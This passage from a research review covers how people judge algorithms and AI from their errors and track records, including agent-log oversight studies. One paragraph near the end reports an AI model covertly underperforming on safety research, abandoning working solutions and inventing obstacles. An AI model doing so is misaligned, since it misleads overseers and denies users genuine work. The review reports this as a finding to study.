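Reich and colleagues attribute the last increase to evidence of learning, but the improving algorithm was also the better choice. Because the three periods overlap, if the algorithm made the same number of assessments each month, it must have been right 80% of the time in months 4 to 6 and 90% in the second half of the year. Few participants probably worked this out, but anyone who saw that the algorithm was now doing better than its yearly average had a good reason to prefer it.

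Another of their studies avoids this problem by using separate years. An algorithm picked art for an online gallery. In one version, 65% of its selections had sold over two years. In the other, 55% had sold two years ago, 60% last year and 65% so far this year. On a scale from 0 (a human curator should choose) to 100 (the algorithm should choose), the average preference was 41 for the steady record and 48 for the improving one. The improving algorithm's recent results were no better and its earlier results were worse, so people were responding to the trend itself. That is sensible if they expected the trend to continue, although three figures are a weak basis for a forecast. An improving record made no significant difference for the human curator, perhaps because people already assume that humans learn.

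The improving records had their worst results first, like the record that put off the entomologists, but they were presented differently. The entomologists went through the labels one by one and had to notice for themselves that the classifier had stopped making mistakes. Reich and colleagues' participants saw the early and late scores side by side before they had any experience of the machine. If presentation explains the different reactions, adding dated scores to a screen might help people recover from a bad first impression, but nobody in these studies tested this on users who had already lost faith in a machine.

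A machine's name alone can also make people more willing to rely on it. Reich and colleagues offered 200 people a small bonus for accurately estimating an artwork's quality, and let them choose between their own estimate and a machine's. When the researchers called the machine an "algorithm", 44% chose it, and when they called it a "machine learning algorithm", 67% did. The name gave participants no evidence that the machine was accurate. It also doesn't mean that a machine will learn from the mistakes its users see because, as Berger and colleagues point out, some systems learn only before release, while others continue afterwards.

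### Slow answers

People also draw conclusions from how long an answer takes. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In most of them, participants imagined a job such as forecasting sales and considered predictions from a colleague or an algorithm. For instance, some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause".

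A slow answer made a colleague's prediction seem more accurate and an algorithm's seem less accurate, but the effect was much larger for the colleague. In the largest study, with 486 people, a colleague's average accuracy rating was 4.85 out of 7 after a slow answer and 3.34 after a fast one. The algorithm's was 4.69 after a slow answer and 4.91 after a fast one. The difference was about seven times as large for the colleague, although the paper's title emphasizes the penalty for slow algorithms.

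Efendić and colleagues explain the difference by how hard people think the task is for humans and for algorithms. In the same study, 81% of those asked about humans said that predicting sales was difficult for humans, while 79% of those asked about algorithms said that it was easy for algorithms. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms, but more effort made only a human's prediction seem more accurate. This accounts well for why slow humans were rated better than fast ones, but not for why slow algorithms were rated worse than fast ones. The researchers suggest that people may have suspected a bug in the slow algorithms.

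The penalty for slow answers grew as people saw more forecasts. In a study of football predictions, 236 people rated twelve forecasts from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow. They rated the fast algorithm's quality 0.44 points higher than the slow one's on the first forecast and 0.78 points higher on the last. In another study, people were more inclined to ignore a slow algorithm and ask a colleague, whereas a fast answer had about the same effect as no information about speed.

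The researchers also tested whether people would act on these impressions. They showed 200 people twelve football predictions, each supposedly made in about 2 or about 12 seconds, let them pick three, and paid them 5p for each correct one. Participants chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the researchers had assigned the times at random, so speed did not indicate which predictions were good. Americans, who knew less about the English league, chose fast predictions 68% of the time, compared with 59% for the British. People who know too little to judge a prediction themselves may rely on cues like speed.

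If the difficulty explanation is right, a pause should do less harm, or even help, when people think a problem is hard for the machine too. Two small experiments, with 100 people each, give this some support. The researchers told participants that some predictions were easy because they rested on nine or ten pieces of information, and that others were very difficult because they rested on only one or two. When the task was difficult, participants judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones. But this result combines human and algorithmic predictions, and a slow answer still helped the humans more than the algorithms. Designers of systems that take longer over harder problems could try telling users which cases are hard, so that users don't mistake a long calculation for a fault.

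## Which mistakes damage trust in a machine most?

Two machines that make the same number of mistakes can lose different amounts of trust, because people also care which cases a machine got wrong, how far off it was and who was harmed. Some of these details help to predict the next mistake, while others only make a mistake more striking. For example, if the driver's app fails mostly on mountain roads, she should stop using it there.

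### Failing at something easy

When a person fails at something easy, we expect them to fail at harder things too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe this expectation with a model like those behind standardised school tests. Each person has some level of ability, each problem has some level of difficulty, and failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. These invented figures illustrate the reasoning:

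| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a strong student fails | 1% | 40% |
| Chance that a weak student fails | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that the student is strong after one failure, if it was 50% before | 5% | 36% |

This works for students because they mostly find the same problems hard. Suppose instead that a good machine fails on 10% of problems and a bad one on 30%, regardless of how hard people find them. One failure then lowers the chance that the machine is good from 50% to 25%, whether people find the problem easy or hard.

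Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect AI, like students, to do worse on problems that humans find harder. They gave 414 maths problems from international school tests to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, and it failed about as often on the problems people found easiest as on the hardest. But participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and only 65% of the hardest.

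Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and estimated its chance of solving another. Their estimates fell further if it had failed an easy problem than a hard one. In the published regression, the difference was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for participants judging a human. People seem to have given less weight to how hard the problem was for humans when they judged the machine, though in this case they should have given it none.

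A mistake can also look worse because no sensible person would make it. A chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a person could conceivably misunderstand the question and give the first one.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected real failures from Dewey, a chatbot for parents, and paired answers that other parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed 905 current or expecting parents either the reasonable failures or the unreasonable ones. Trust fell 75% further among those who saw the unreasonable failures. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the unreasonable-failures group and 15 (3.3%) in the other went on to use Dewey.

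Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. This shows that people who had seen only failures could easily underrate Dewey, but it doesn't show that bizarre failures are no worse a sign than sensible ones. Testing that would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those with more bizarre failures also gave fewer useful answers.

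Errors on easy tasks can also make people reject a machine's help when they most need it. In two experiments from 2006, participants searched for targets with an automated aid. Those whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than those whose aid failed only on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall.

### An experiment in which easy errors made little difference

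In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the same penalty for easy errors, though they had expected to. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and its failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

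Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earned 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The researchers preregistered both predictions, so they could not have chosen them to fit the results.

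The experiment could still have missed a real penalty for easy errors. Anthis and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but making five errors instead of one lowered bids by only 6 cents. If two errors on easy diagrams were as damaging as four on hard ones, the experiment might well have missed it.

Bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, each chance would have been worth 20 cents less after five errors (25 cents) than after one (45 cents). Participants had to write the requests themselves and may have doubted they could do it well, which would help explain why even the highest average bid was only 27 cents. The weak response is also consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found, described in the previous section.

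Several differences between the experiments could explain why easy errors seemed to matter less here. One is that participants could fairly easily learn when the tool would fail, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end. The participants who judged ChatGPT saw a single result, so they had no pattern to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear enough. Participants who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could also have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid unchanged.

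The results may also depend on what the experiments measured. Anthis and colleagues did find that easy errors lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than hard errors did (p = 0.036), so the same errors might change opinions without changing bids much. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's results just before bidding, which may have drawn their attention to how many errors it made and away from which diagrams it got wrong.

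By 2026, many people had heard that AI can solve hard problems and fail simple ones. Among participants who had seen five easy errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less than the others. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory comparison of many subgroups, so it needs to be tested in a new study. If it replicates, easy errors may damage trust less as people get used to them.

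### Rare large errors and frequent small ones

Dietvorst and Bharti propose in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020) that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting errors, so each additional bit of error bothers them less. For example, a driver who is already ten minutes late may be less bothered by one more minute than she was by the first. They found evidence for diminishing sensitivity in nine studies with 4,820 participants.

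Diminishing sensitivity to error can lead people to prefer the forecaster with the larger average error. Suppose how bad an error feels is the square root of its size. A machine that is always off by 4 then feels worse on average than a human who is off by 0 or 9 with equal odds (2 versus 1.5), even though the human's average error is larger (4.5 versus 4).

| | Errors | Average error | Average felt cost (square root) | Average cost if harm grows with the square |
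|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 4 every time | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Human | 0 or 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 40.5 |

The human is less accurate on average but feels better to rely on because half of their forecasts are perfect. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes relying on the human as accepting a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones.

This could explain why people reject algorithms more often when outcomes are hard to predict. If the machine in the example were always off by 1, its error would feel like 1, and people would choose the machine over the human. In a field where luck plays a larger role, even the best possible machine might be off by 4, and people would then choose the human.

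Such a preference can be reasonable. If the driver has a plane to catch, missing it by 5 minutes is as bad as missing it by 50. Some of the original algorithm-aversion studies similarly paid no more for a near miss than for a large one. But where large errors do disproportionate harm, as with the dose of a dangerous drug, the same preference is harmful. In the last column of the table, the human does more than twice as much harm as the machine.

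Diminishing sensitivity can't explain every refusal, since many people in the airline studies rejected the model despite thinking it more likely to be perfect.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) compared frequent small errors with rare large ones. Its 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants were told that wind mattered most and that they could ignore temperature. For the hard crop, they had to work out the rule themselves. They saw 20 example rounds, made 10 practice predictions with feedback, and then decided in 10 paid rounds whether to use their own prediction or an AI system's. Each unit of error cost one coin, so only the average error should have mattered.

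In some groups, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, and its only errors came from random variation in the crops' needs. For about half of these participants, the needs varied by up to 5 units either way in every round. For the rest, the variation was zero in 80% of rounds and up to 27 units in the others. The average error was nearly the same, but under the square-root rule, the frequent small errors would feel about twice as bad as the rare large ones. Diminishing sensitivity therefore predicts more delegation when the errors are rare and large.

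The results did not clearly support this. For the easy crop, participants delegated 46% of predictions when errors were frequent and small and 52% when they were rare and large. For the hard crop, the figures were 78% and 71%. Neither difference was significant in the main analysis, but the hard-crop difference became significant after the researchers controlled for risk attitudes and numeracy.

This is an imperfect test because the random variation also affected the participants' own predictions. With the hard crop, people were more confident in themselves when large shocks were rare, although their average error was larger (13.8 units compared with 12.0). Erlei and colleagues suggest that seeing many rounds without random variation made people feel they had understood the rule. A record with many perfect outcomes may therefore increase people's trust in themselves as well as in the machine.

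### False alarms and misses

A machine that looks for something can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, reporting something that isn't there, or it can miss something that is. Suppose two apps warn drivers about traffic jams. Over 1,000 trips, 40 of which have jams, each app makes 20 errors.

| | Missed jams | False alarms | Accuracy | Warnings that are right | Trips without a warning that have no jam |
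|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 20 | 0 | 98% | 20 of 20 | 960 of 980 |
| App B | 0 | 20 | 98% | 40 of 60 | 940 of 940 |

She should always believe A's warnings, but if she has a plane to catch, she might check the traffic herself when A gives no warning. With B, she should trust the lack of a warning, but might check the traffic when it gives one. An error should change only how she responds to that kind of signal on later trips, so B's false alarms shouldn't make her doubt it when it gives no warning.

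*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research in which both false alarms and missed problems made people follow automated systems less, and false alarms in particular made people respond less to alarms. In one experiment, participants did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor another system. They performed worse when the aid tended to give false alarms than when it tended to miss problems. With false alarms, they were slowed down by checking every alert, and they also made more errors when the alerts were right. When the aid tended to miss problems, they watched the raw data themselves.

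But in the 2006 target-search experiments, false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust, so false alarms aren't always worse. How easy each error is to notice might matter. Matzen and colleagues had people look for a T among similar L-shaped letters, with a box around the letter that a simulated AI model had picked out. Participants could catch a false alarm by looking inside the box, but to catch a miss they had to search the whole image. They caught most false alarms but overlooked many misses, and the errors they didn't notice couldn't reduce their trust in the model.

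Designers often have good reason to accept many false alarms. In the river example from the first section, a missed warm day cost 100 and a false alarm cost 3. With no expert to ask, the system should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a warm day exceeds 3 in 103, or about 3%. Alarms raised right at that threshold would be false about 97% of the time, but raising them would still be the right choice. Users who ignore the system's alarms because so many are false would suffer the misses that the designers had tried to avoid.

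### Errors in one task and trust in another

Erlei and colleagues also tested whether errors on one crop affected delegation on the other. In some groups, the AI made the best possible predictions for the easy crop but large additional errors on the hard one. Participants could see that it was still good at the easy crop, and they chose separately for each. Even so, they delegated fewer of the easy predictions than when the AI was good at both:

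| Crop that participants could delegate | Random variation | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | large, rare | 71% | 82% |

A system that misjudges one crop may well misjudge another, so it is reasonable to suspect the AI at first. But after 30 rounds of evidence about the easy crop, the AI's errors on the hard crop should have added little to what participants knew about its accuracy on the easy one. With rare large variation, those errors did not significantly change participants' confidence in the AI's predictions for the easy crop or their estimates of its accuracy there. Participants still delegated less, so at least some of them may have made an intent error rather than misread the AI's record.

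Only one of the two differences for the hard crop was significant, and it went in the opposite direction. When the AI made steady, moderate errors on the easy crop, participants delegated more of the hard predictions, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps the AI's accuracy on the hard crop looked more impressive beside its mistakes on the easy one. This increase should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

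Other evidence also suggests that people expect a machine to be good or bad at everything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't. (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people tended to overestimate AI systems relative to themselves.)

This expectation can lead to overreliance as well as underreliance. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people delegated maths problems to a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The human solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best choice was to use the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both when it had a name and a human-like way of answering, compared with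 15% when the researchers described it as a "black box". The AI's success on hard problems apparently made some people overlook its weakness on easy ones, especially when it seemed like a person.

### Errors that show bias

Errors can also fall mostly on one group of people. In the University of Toronto study *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) asked 179 online workers to evaluate predictions about whether ten loan applicants would repay. Some workers believed the predictions came from a credit analyst, and others from a statistical model. Eight applicants had repaid, but the predictions wrongly marked four of them as likely to default. These four were two men and two women in the unbiased version, but in the biased version they were all the women who had repaid.

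Workers saw the real outcome after each prediction and rated the predictor from 1 to 5. They gave the analyst and the model similar ratings until the first error, then rated the model as less accurate, less fair and less trustworthy than the analyst, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. This is evidence that people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistakes, which most experiments in the earlier sections did not find. But the workers never had to choose which predictor to rely on.

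Mok and colleagues also conclude that people punish a model more than an analyst for biased errors. After the first error, the model's ratings fell significantly further than the analyst's in the biased version. They also fell further in the unbiased version, but the differences were not significant.

This comparison has two problems. First, a significant difference in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ. Second, workers had little evidence of bias when they saw the first error. The applicants appeared in random order, so the first error came at about the second applicant on average. By then, a worker in the biased version had seen one woman wrongly marked as a risk, which could also happen in the unbiased version.

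The final ratings are more informative because workers had seen all ten applicants by then. Workers rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model. In written comments, two workers praised the biased analyst as fair, while others called the biased model sexist. Mok and colleagues suggest that people may expect human assessors to make biased mistakes.

The biased predictions were wrong for every woman who had repaid and right for every man who had, so anyone who knew this could have predicted the errors, whether the predictor was an analyst or a model. The model's bias might still be more worrying, since a bank could use one model for all its applicants, while an analyst sees only some of them. That affects how many people the bias would harm, but not how likely the next prediction is to be wrong.

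### Which mistakes help to predict the next one?

A feature of past errors helps predict new ones if the machine's error rate differs between cases with and without that feature. Someone with a long enough record can check this directly. The driver, for example, could compare her app's error rates on mountain roads and motorways. The same check on ChatGPT's answers to the maths problems showed that a problem's difficulty for humans was almost useless for predicting errors, even though participants relied on it.

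The size of an error is harder to interpret. A large error may expose a fault that will recur, or it may be bad luck. When the AI in the farming experiment used the right formula but an unpredictable shock made its forecast wrong by 20 units, nobody else could have forecast the shock either. The error was a reason to expect occasional large errors from any forecaster, but not to prefer a human. If the formula was wrong, the error was a reason to switch. To tell a faulty formula from bad luck, people need to know how well a human did on the same cases.

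How strange a mistake looks is weaker evidence of a machine's reliability, unless strange mistakes have accompanied other failures in that machine's record. Developers may still want to prevent strange mistakes. A researcher interviewed in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms* suggests training chatbots to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, rather than simply to give as many good answers as possible. This could help people who wrongly give up on an accurate chatbot. But it could also make the remaining mistakes look more sensible without making them rarer, and users who already trusted the chatbot too much would have less reason to check its answers.

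## What happens when errors stay out of sight?

Many errors go unseen because people learn the outcomes of only some decisions, and which outcomes they learn depends on what they decided. This is called selective feedback. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends her the money. Selective feedback can make a good machine look worse than the person it would replace, even to someone who keeps careful records.

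### Wrong rejections leave no trace

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, and 80 of them would repay it. A loan officer and a machine each judge every application without seeing the other's answer.

| | Both approve | Only the officer approves | Only the machine approves | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 80 |
| Would default | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

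If the officer decides, the bank lends to 60 people and 6 of them default, so her visible error rate is 10%. But she also rejects 26 people who would have repaid, so she is wrong about 32 of the 100 applicants. If the machine decides, the bank lends to 80 people and 10 default, for a visible error rate of 12.5%. The machine wrongly rejects only 10 people, so its true error rate is 20%. In the bank's records, the officer looks slightly better, although she makes 60% more mistakes.

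The officer might still be the right choice, because a default usually costs more than a lost customer. She lets through 4 fewer defaulters than the machine but turns away 16 more good customers, so the machine is better only if a default costs less than four times as much as a lost customer. The bank can't tell from its books which is better, because they don't record the good customers either one turned away.

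An officer who uses the machine only as an adviser gets an even more misleading picture. She can check its advice only on the 60 loans she approved. The machine advised against 7 of those, and she was right about 4 of them. It also recommended 27 people she rejected, and it was right about 20 of them, but she never learns this. The machine was right in 23 of the 34 disagreements, but the outcomes she sees are evidence that she is the better judge.

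The bank could find out by lending to some of the people she rejected. If it picked 9 of those 27 at random, about 7 would repay and about 2 would default.

### Learning about a machine while deciding whether to follow it

More experience doesn't necessarily solve the officer's problem. The reason comes out clearly in a mathematical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, which they illustrate with a doctor deciding whether to order biopsies. The model makes these assumptions:

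- The doctor and the machine each form an opinion about every patient, and their mistakes are unrelated.
- The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and she doesn't know which.
- She combines the two opinions, giving the machine's more weight the more she believes in it, and orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer seems high enough.
- She checks whether the machine was right, and revises her belief about it, only when she orders the biopsy. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls this "verification bias".

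If the machine is better than the doctor but few patients need a biopsy, her belief in it rises and falls forever, and she keeps overruling it from time to time. If the machine is worse and most patients need a biopsy, she may become permanently convinced that it is better. In all other cases, she eventually learns which of them is better.

A doctor can lose trust in a good machine if she checks only the patients it flags. Suppose a better machine flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy patients, while a worse one flags 60% of cancers and 30% of healthy patients. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. A doctor who follows the better machine orders 180 biopsies, which find 90 cancers and 90 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, each cancer found multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each false alarm divides them by 0.3/0.1 = 3. Since she sees as many false alarms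 as cancers, her trust falls. The machine also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, which would have more than restored her trust, but she never checked them.

Once the doctor's trust is low enough, she relies on her own opinion. She then orders biopsies for some patients the machine had cleared as well as some it had flagged. This gives her a fairer sample of its work, so her trust recovers. She starts following the machine again, and the false alarms accumulate as before.

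A doctor can keep trusting a bad machine if most cases need action. Suppose 70 out of 100 patients need a treatment and she follows the worse machine. She treats 51 people and learns that 42 of them needed it, which is a good enough record to raise her trust. She never learns about the 28 patients the machine missed. With these accuracy figures, her belief can swing forever when up to about 23% of cases need action, and she can end up permanently trusting the worse machine when more than about 58% do.

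The doctor in the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly to every biopsy but ignores how often the machine raises an alarm. In the cancer example, the better machine flags 18% of all patients and the worse one 33%. A doctor who knew these figures in advance could tell the machines apart by counting alarms, without learning any outcomes. The permanent failures therefore depend on her neglecting this evidence as well as on the missing outcomes. A real doctor might well neglect it, or not know what rate of alarms to expect, but the theorem is about an idealised doctor and doesn't show how real ones behave.

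De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a doctor who always follows her own opinion, and only records the machine's assessment, does eventually learn whether the machine is better than she is. This is a good argument for running a machine in the background for a while before anyone relies on it. However, the proof assumes that the doctor's mistakes and the machine's are unrelated. If both miss the same kind of tumour, she won't order the biopsies that would reveal the error.

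The model gives another possible reason why people reject good machines. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school, points out that someone who keeps overruling an algorithm may have no inherent mistrust of it. Her behavior would look the same as algorithm aversion. An employer who wanted to tell the difference could show her how the machine did on cases whose outcomes she never saw, if those outcomes are known.

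### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People who rarely learn whether a machine was right can still see whether it agrees with them, and may judge it by that. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether agreement affects how much people rely on a machine. They gave 301 online workers the same kind of speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used, but never told the workers whether their own answers or the model's advice had been right.

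People in a pilot study had answered the first 20 questions confidently, although the majority answer was wrong on six. Lu and Yin built three models that each got 14 of the 20 right. One gave the majority answer on 8 questions, another on 14 and the third on all 20. On the last ten questions, which people were less sure about, the three models gave identical answers.

Workers whose model had agreed with them more often in the first part switched to its answers more often in the second, whether those answers were right or wrong. They also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

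But the model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes as most people, so it couldn't have corrected any of them. The model that agreed on only 8 questions was right on all six. It was also wrong on six that most people got right, so someone using it would have needed to choose between answers carefully. People relied more on the model that always agreed, even though it could offer them almost no help.

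Agreement can be real evidence of accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, if a person is right with probability *h*, a machine is right with probability *m* and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they agree is

*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*).

How often people agree with a machine is a better guide to its accuracy when they are accurate themselves, and so need its help less. Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate machine on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 56%. For someone who is right 55% of the time, those figures are 54% and 51%, which are hard to tell apart. Someone who is guessing will agree with every machine half the time.

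Agreement between a person and a machine is also misleading when both make the same mistakes. A machine that copied the loan officer's decisions would agree with her about all 100 applicants and be wrong about 32 of them. The more accurate machine in the table agrees with her about only 66.

Showing people the model's accuracy seems to fix much of this. After the first 20 questions of a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers that the model had got either 50% or 80% of those questions right. Workers then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. Workers with the 80% model relied on it slightly more if it had often disagreed with them, perhaps because the disagreement made them doubt themselves, but this difference could be due to chance.

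This is a good reason to show people a summary figure when they can't see individual outcomes. But if the bank calculates the figure only from the loans it approved, the figure will have the same gap as the officer's own experience. In the example, the machine was wrong on 7 of those 60 loans and the officer was wrong on 6.

People's confidence in their own answers also affected their reliance on the model. In a third experiment, the model contradicted some workers on questions they were likely to feel sure about. This reduced their reliance on the model if it had otherwise agreed with them mainly on questions they felt sure about, but had no detectable effect if it had agreed mainly on questions they were unsure about. Lu and Yin worry that people who think they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a machine contradicts something they do know.

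### Outcomes that people see but don't use

People can miss an error even when they see every outcome. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a new drug. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, half of them supposedly classified by an AI system as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. In fact, the drug's effectiveness was the same for both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether that patient recovered, treated or not.

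| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
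| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. Because they gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 19 out of 30 in that group would have recovered, compared with about 14 out of 30 in the other. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups using only the patients who got the drug.

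Even this comparison would have been weak evidence. A typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, so the margin of error on the difference in recovery rates was roughly 28 percentage points. Someone who initially trusted the labels had no compelling reason to stop after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn from the evidence, but they accept that deferring to the AI could have been sensible when the disease was unfamiliar.

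The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. A typical physician saw about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones recover at about the same rate, and still rated a useless drug as moderately effective. Some may have rated the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway. That would explain why the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, but not why ratings were lower for the other group, where treated patients recovered just as often. The labels must therefore have influenced the physicians as well.

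It isn't clear how much the AI contributed to this, because no group of physicians got the same labels from another source. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable didn't follow its labels noticeably more than the others did. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in a 2025 study by Vinas and others that didn't emphasise AI. People may simply find it hard to unlearn a classification once they have started acting on it.

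### Errors in an agent's log

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and usually produce a log of what they have done. A person checking the log has to find any errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and run code. Its log contains its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

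In one task of the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six people, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed but still didn't get the right answer.

The second study tried three ways of summarising the log. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, they recognised 65%. The tasks differed between the summaries, so those shown with the flowchart may have been harder. The flowchart may also have made errors harder to notice because it emphasises the agent's process, which can be sensible even when the agent misreads a price. Participants who accepted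 wrong answers often explained that the process seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full log. They marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary log for four answers and the redesigned log for the other four.

| | Ordinary log | Redesigned log |
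|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row, inferred from the published averages, make the result look worse than the overall accuracy does. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, and the two extra correct judgments came from people no longer rejecting right answers. The redesign apparently saved time, but it also made people more confident about the errors they missed. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance.

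One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the researchers based the marks on the agent's own account of its work. If the log wrongly described a requirement as met, the requirement got a green tick, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect contributed to the false confidence. The same could happen when people approve an agent's actions based on a summary the agent wrote. Participants could use a browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have helped them catch errors with both displays, but they said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

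### Seeing the machine's answers

A person can also check a machine's work by answering the question again while looking at the machine's suggestions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. On their own, people got 28.4% of these questions right. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they got 38.3% right, about the same as the model alone (37.7%).

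Nearly all of the reliable improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, and found that people tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second even when the second was right.

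Some of the gap is unavoidable, though, since copying a machine's first answer can help only when that answer is right. Accuracy on the other questions didn't fall, so the wrong suggestions did no detectable harm overall. But a display that helps mainly when the machine is right has little value for someone whose job is to catch its errors. People also had few chances to catch errors, since the model was wrong and people were right only 8.9% of the time across the wider set of questions. The participants were lay people, and experts might have caught more.

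The researchers also tested a display that split each question into smaller ones. The model answered those it was sure about and left the rest to people. This helped with some kinds of question, such as those about long texts, but not with detecting deception by an AI. The model had divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the smaller questions were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered them all correctly and still missed the deception.

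Some failures would not appear in a user's record. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. A user who saw only the results could easily have concluded that the tasks were hard.

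## When is a past record a poor guide to the next case?

Even if a record is accurate and people read it correctly, it can be a poor basis for deciding who should do the next case. It may cover too few cases to separate skill from luck, or its cases may differ from the next one. The machine may have changed since, and whoever supplied the record may profit from delegation. These problems are in addition to the missing outcomes described in the previous section.

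### How many cases are enough?

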